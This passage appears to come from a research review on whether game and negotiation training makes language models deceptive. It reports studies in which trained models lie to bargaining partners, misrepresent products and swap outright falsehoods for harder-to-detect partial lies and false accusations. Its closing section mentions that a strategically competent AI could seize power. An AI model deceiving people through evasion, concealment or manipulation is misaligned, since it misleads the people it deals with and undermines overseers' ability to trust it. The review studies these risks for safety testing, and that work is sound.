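Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured this effect by training Qwen3-8B to bargain for profit and having another model rate its honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful to the other side). Honesty fell by 0.35 points after training as a buyer and by up to 0.72 after training as a seller. One trained seller raised prices so far that its untrained buyers paid, on average, more than the goods were worth to them. The training used cheap groceries and household goods, but honesty also fell when the model bargained over much more expensive products.

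In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found something similar when models competed to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful or misleading content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, although some changes were small. The share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent.

Both studies tested for dishonesty in the kind of task the model had practised. He et al. provide the only direct test here of whether deception learned in games appears outside them. They tested their model in 290 conversations in which an assistant had a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zip. The table shows the results in percent.

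| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 updates | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

Reinforcement learning on the games changed how the model deceived people, replacing outright falsehoods with evasion and concealment, but did not clearly change how often it told the truth. The same shift happened within the games. When the model had a secret to hide, the share of its speeches that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22 percent after imitation to 40 percent by the end of training, while the share containing a known falsehood fell from 13 to 7 percent. A suspicion is harder for other players to disprove than a false claim, which they can check against the record of the game.

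This is evidence that a style of deception can transfer, and a partial lie may be harder to detect than an outright one. The evidence comes from one small model, though, and GPT-6-Luna both played the human and judged the answers. The experiment also lacked a control trained by reinforcement learning on something other than games.

Models can also deceive without game training. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a resource game in which models announced their next move, and 44 percent of the announcements were dishonest even when the models had not been given permission to lie. Training can also reduce deception, as *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) shows using reinforcement learning over whole conversations. What the reward favours seems to matter most. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025)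 gives a broader reason for caution. In that experiment, which involved no games, rewarding models for wrong answers in one narrow subject led to harmful behaviour in many others.

### Consequences for safety

Developers should test for strategic ability even in models they never trained on strategy. Such ability could come from games, general training or both, so a developer can't rule it out by checking the training data for negotiation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) adds that training gives models strategic tendencies that no developer chose. In its experiments, models from different companies behaved alike in competition but differed in how much they cooperated, a difference that ordinary capability tests don't measure.

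Such a test needs more than one opponent. If tested only against Gemma, He and colleagues' model would have seemed much better at hiding its role after training, but it had made no progress against a new opponent. Testers should also try giving the model a short period of strategic training first. Liu, Chen and colleagues' model earned almost nothing as a buyer at the start, but after 60 rounds of training on 802 products it beat far larger models. Testing only the original model would not have shown how little training it needed to bargain well. The tests should also measure how honest the model is, including whether it tells partial lies.

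The evidence justifies concern about rapid progress in short negotiations with a clear score, where training is cheap and companies have an obvious reason to do it, but not a forecast that games will soon produce agents that can carry out strategies over years. Doubts about games are only partly reassuring, because strategic competence may improve with general ability anyway. The danger would also depend on what else changes. One commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* expects strategic agents to have only a limited advantage at first, since people would have other AI tools to help them.

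Strategic competence could also make AI safer. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* suggests that a strategically competent AI might recognise that building still more powerful AI is too dangerous, and help people agree to a pause. The essay warns that if the AI's goals conflict with people's, the same competence could help it take power. Anyone trying this approach would need to know whether the training had also made the model better at hiding things.
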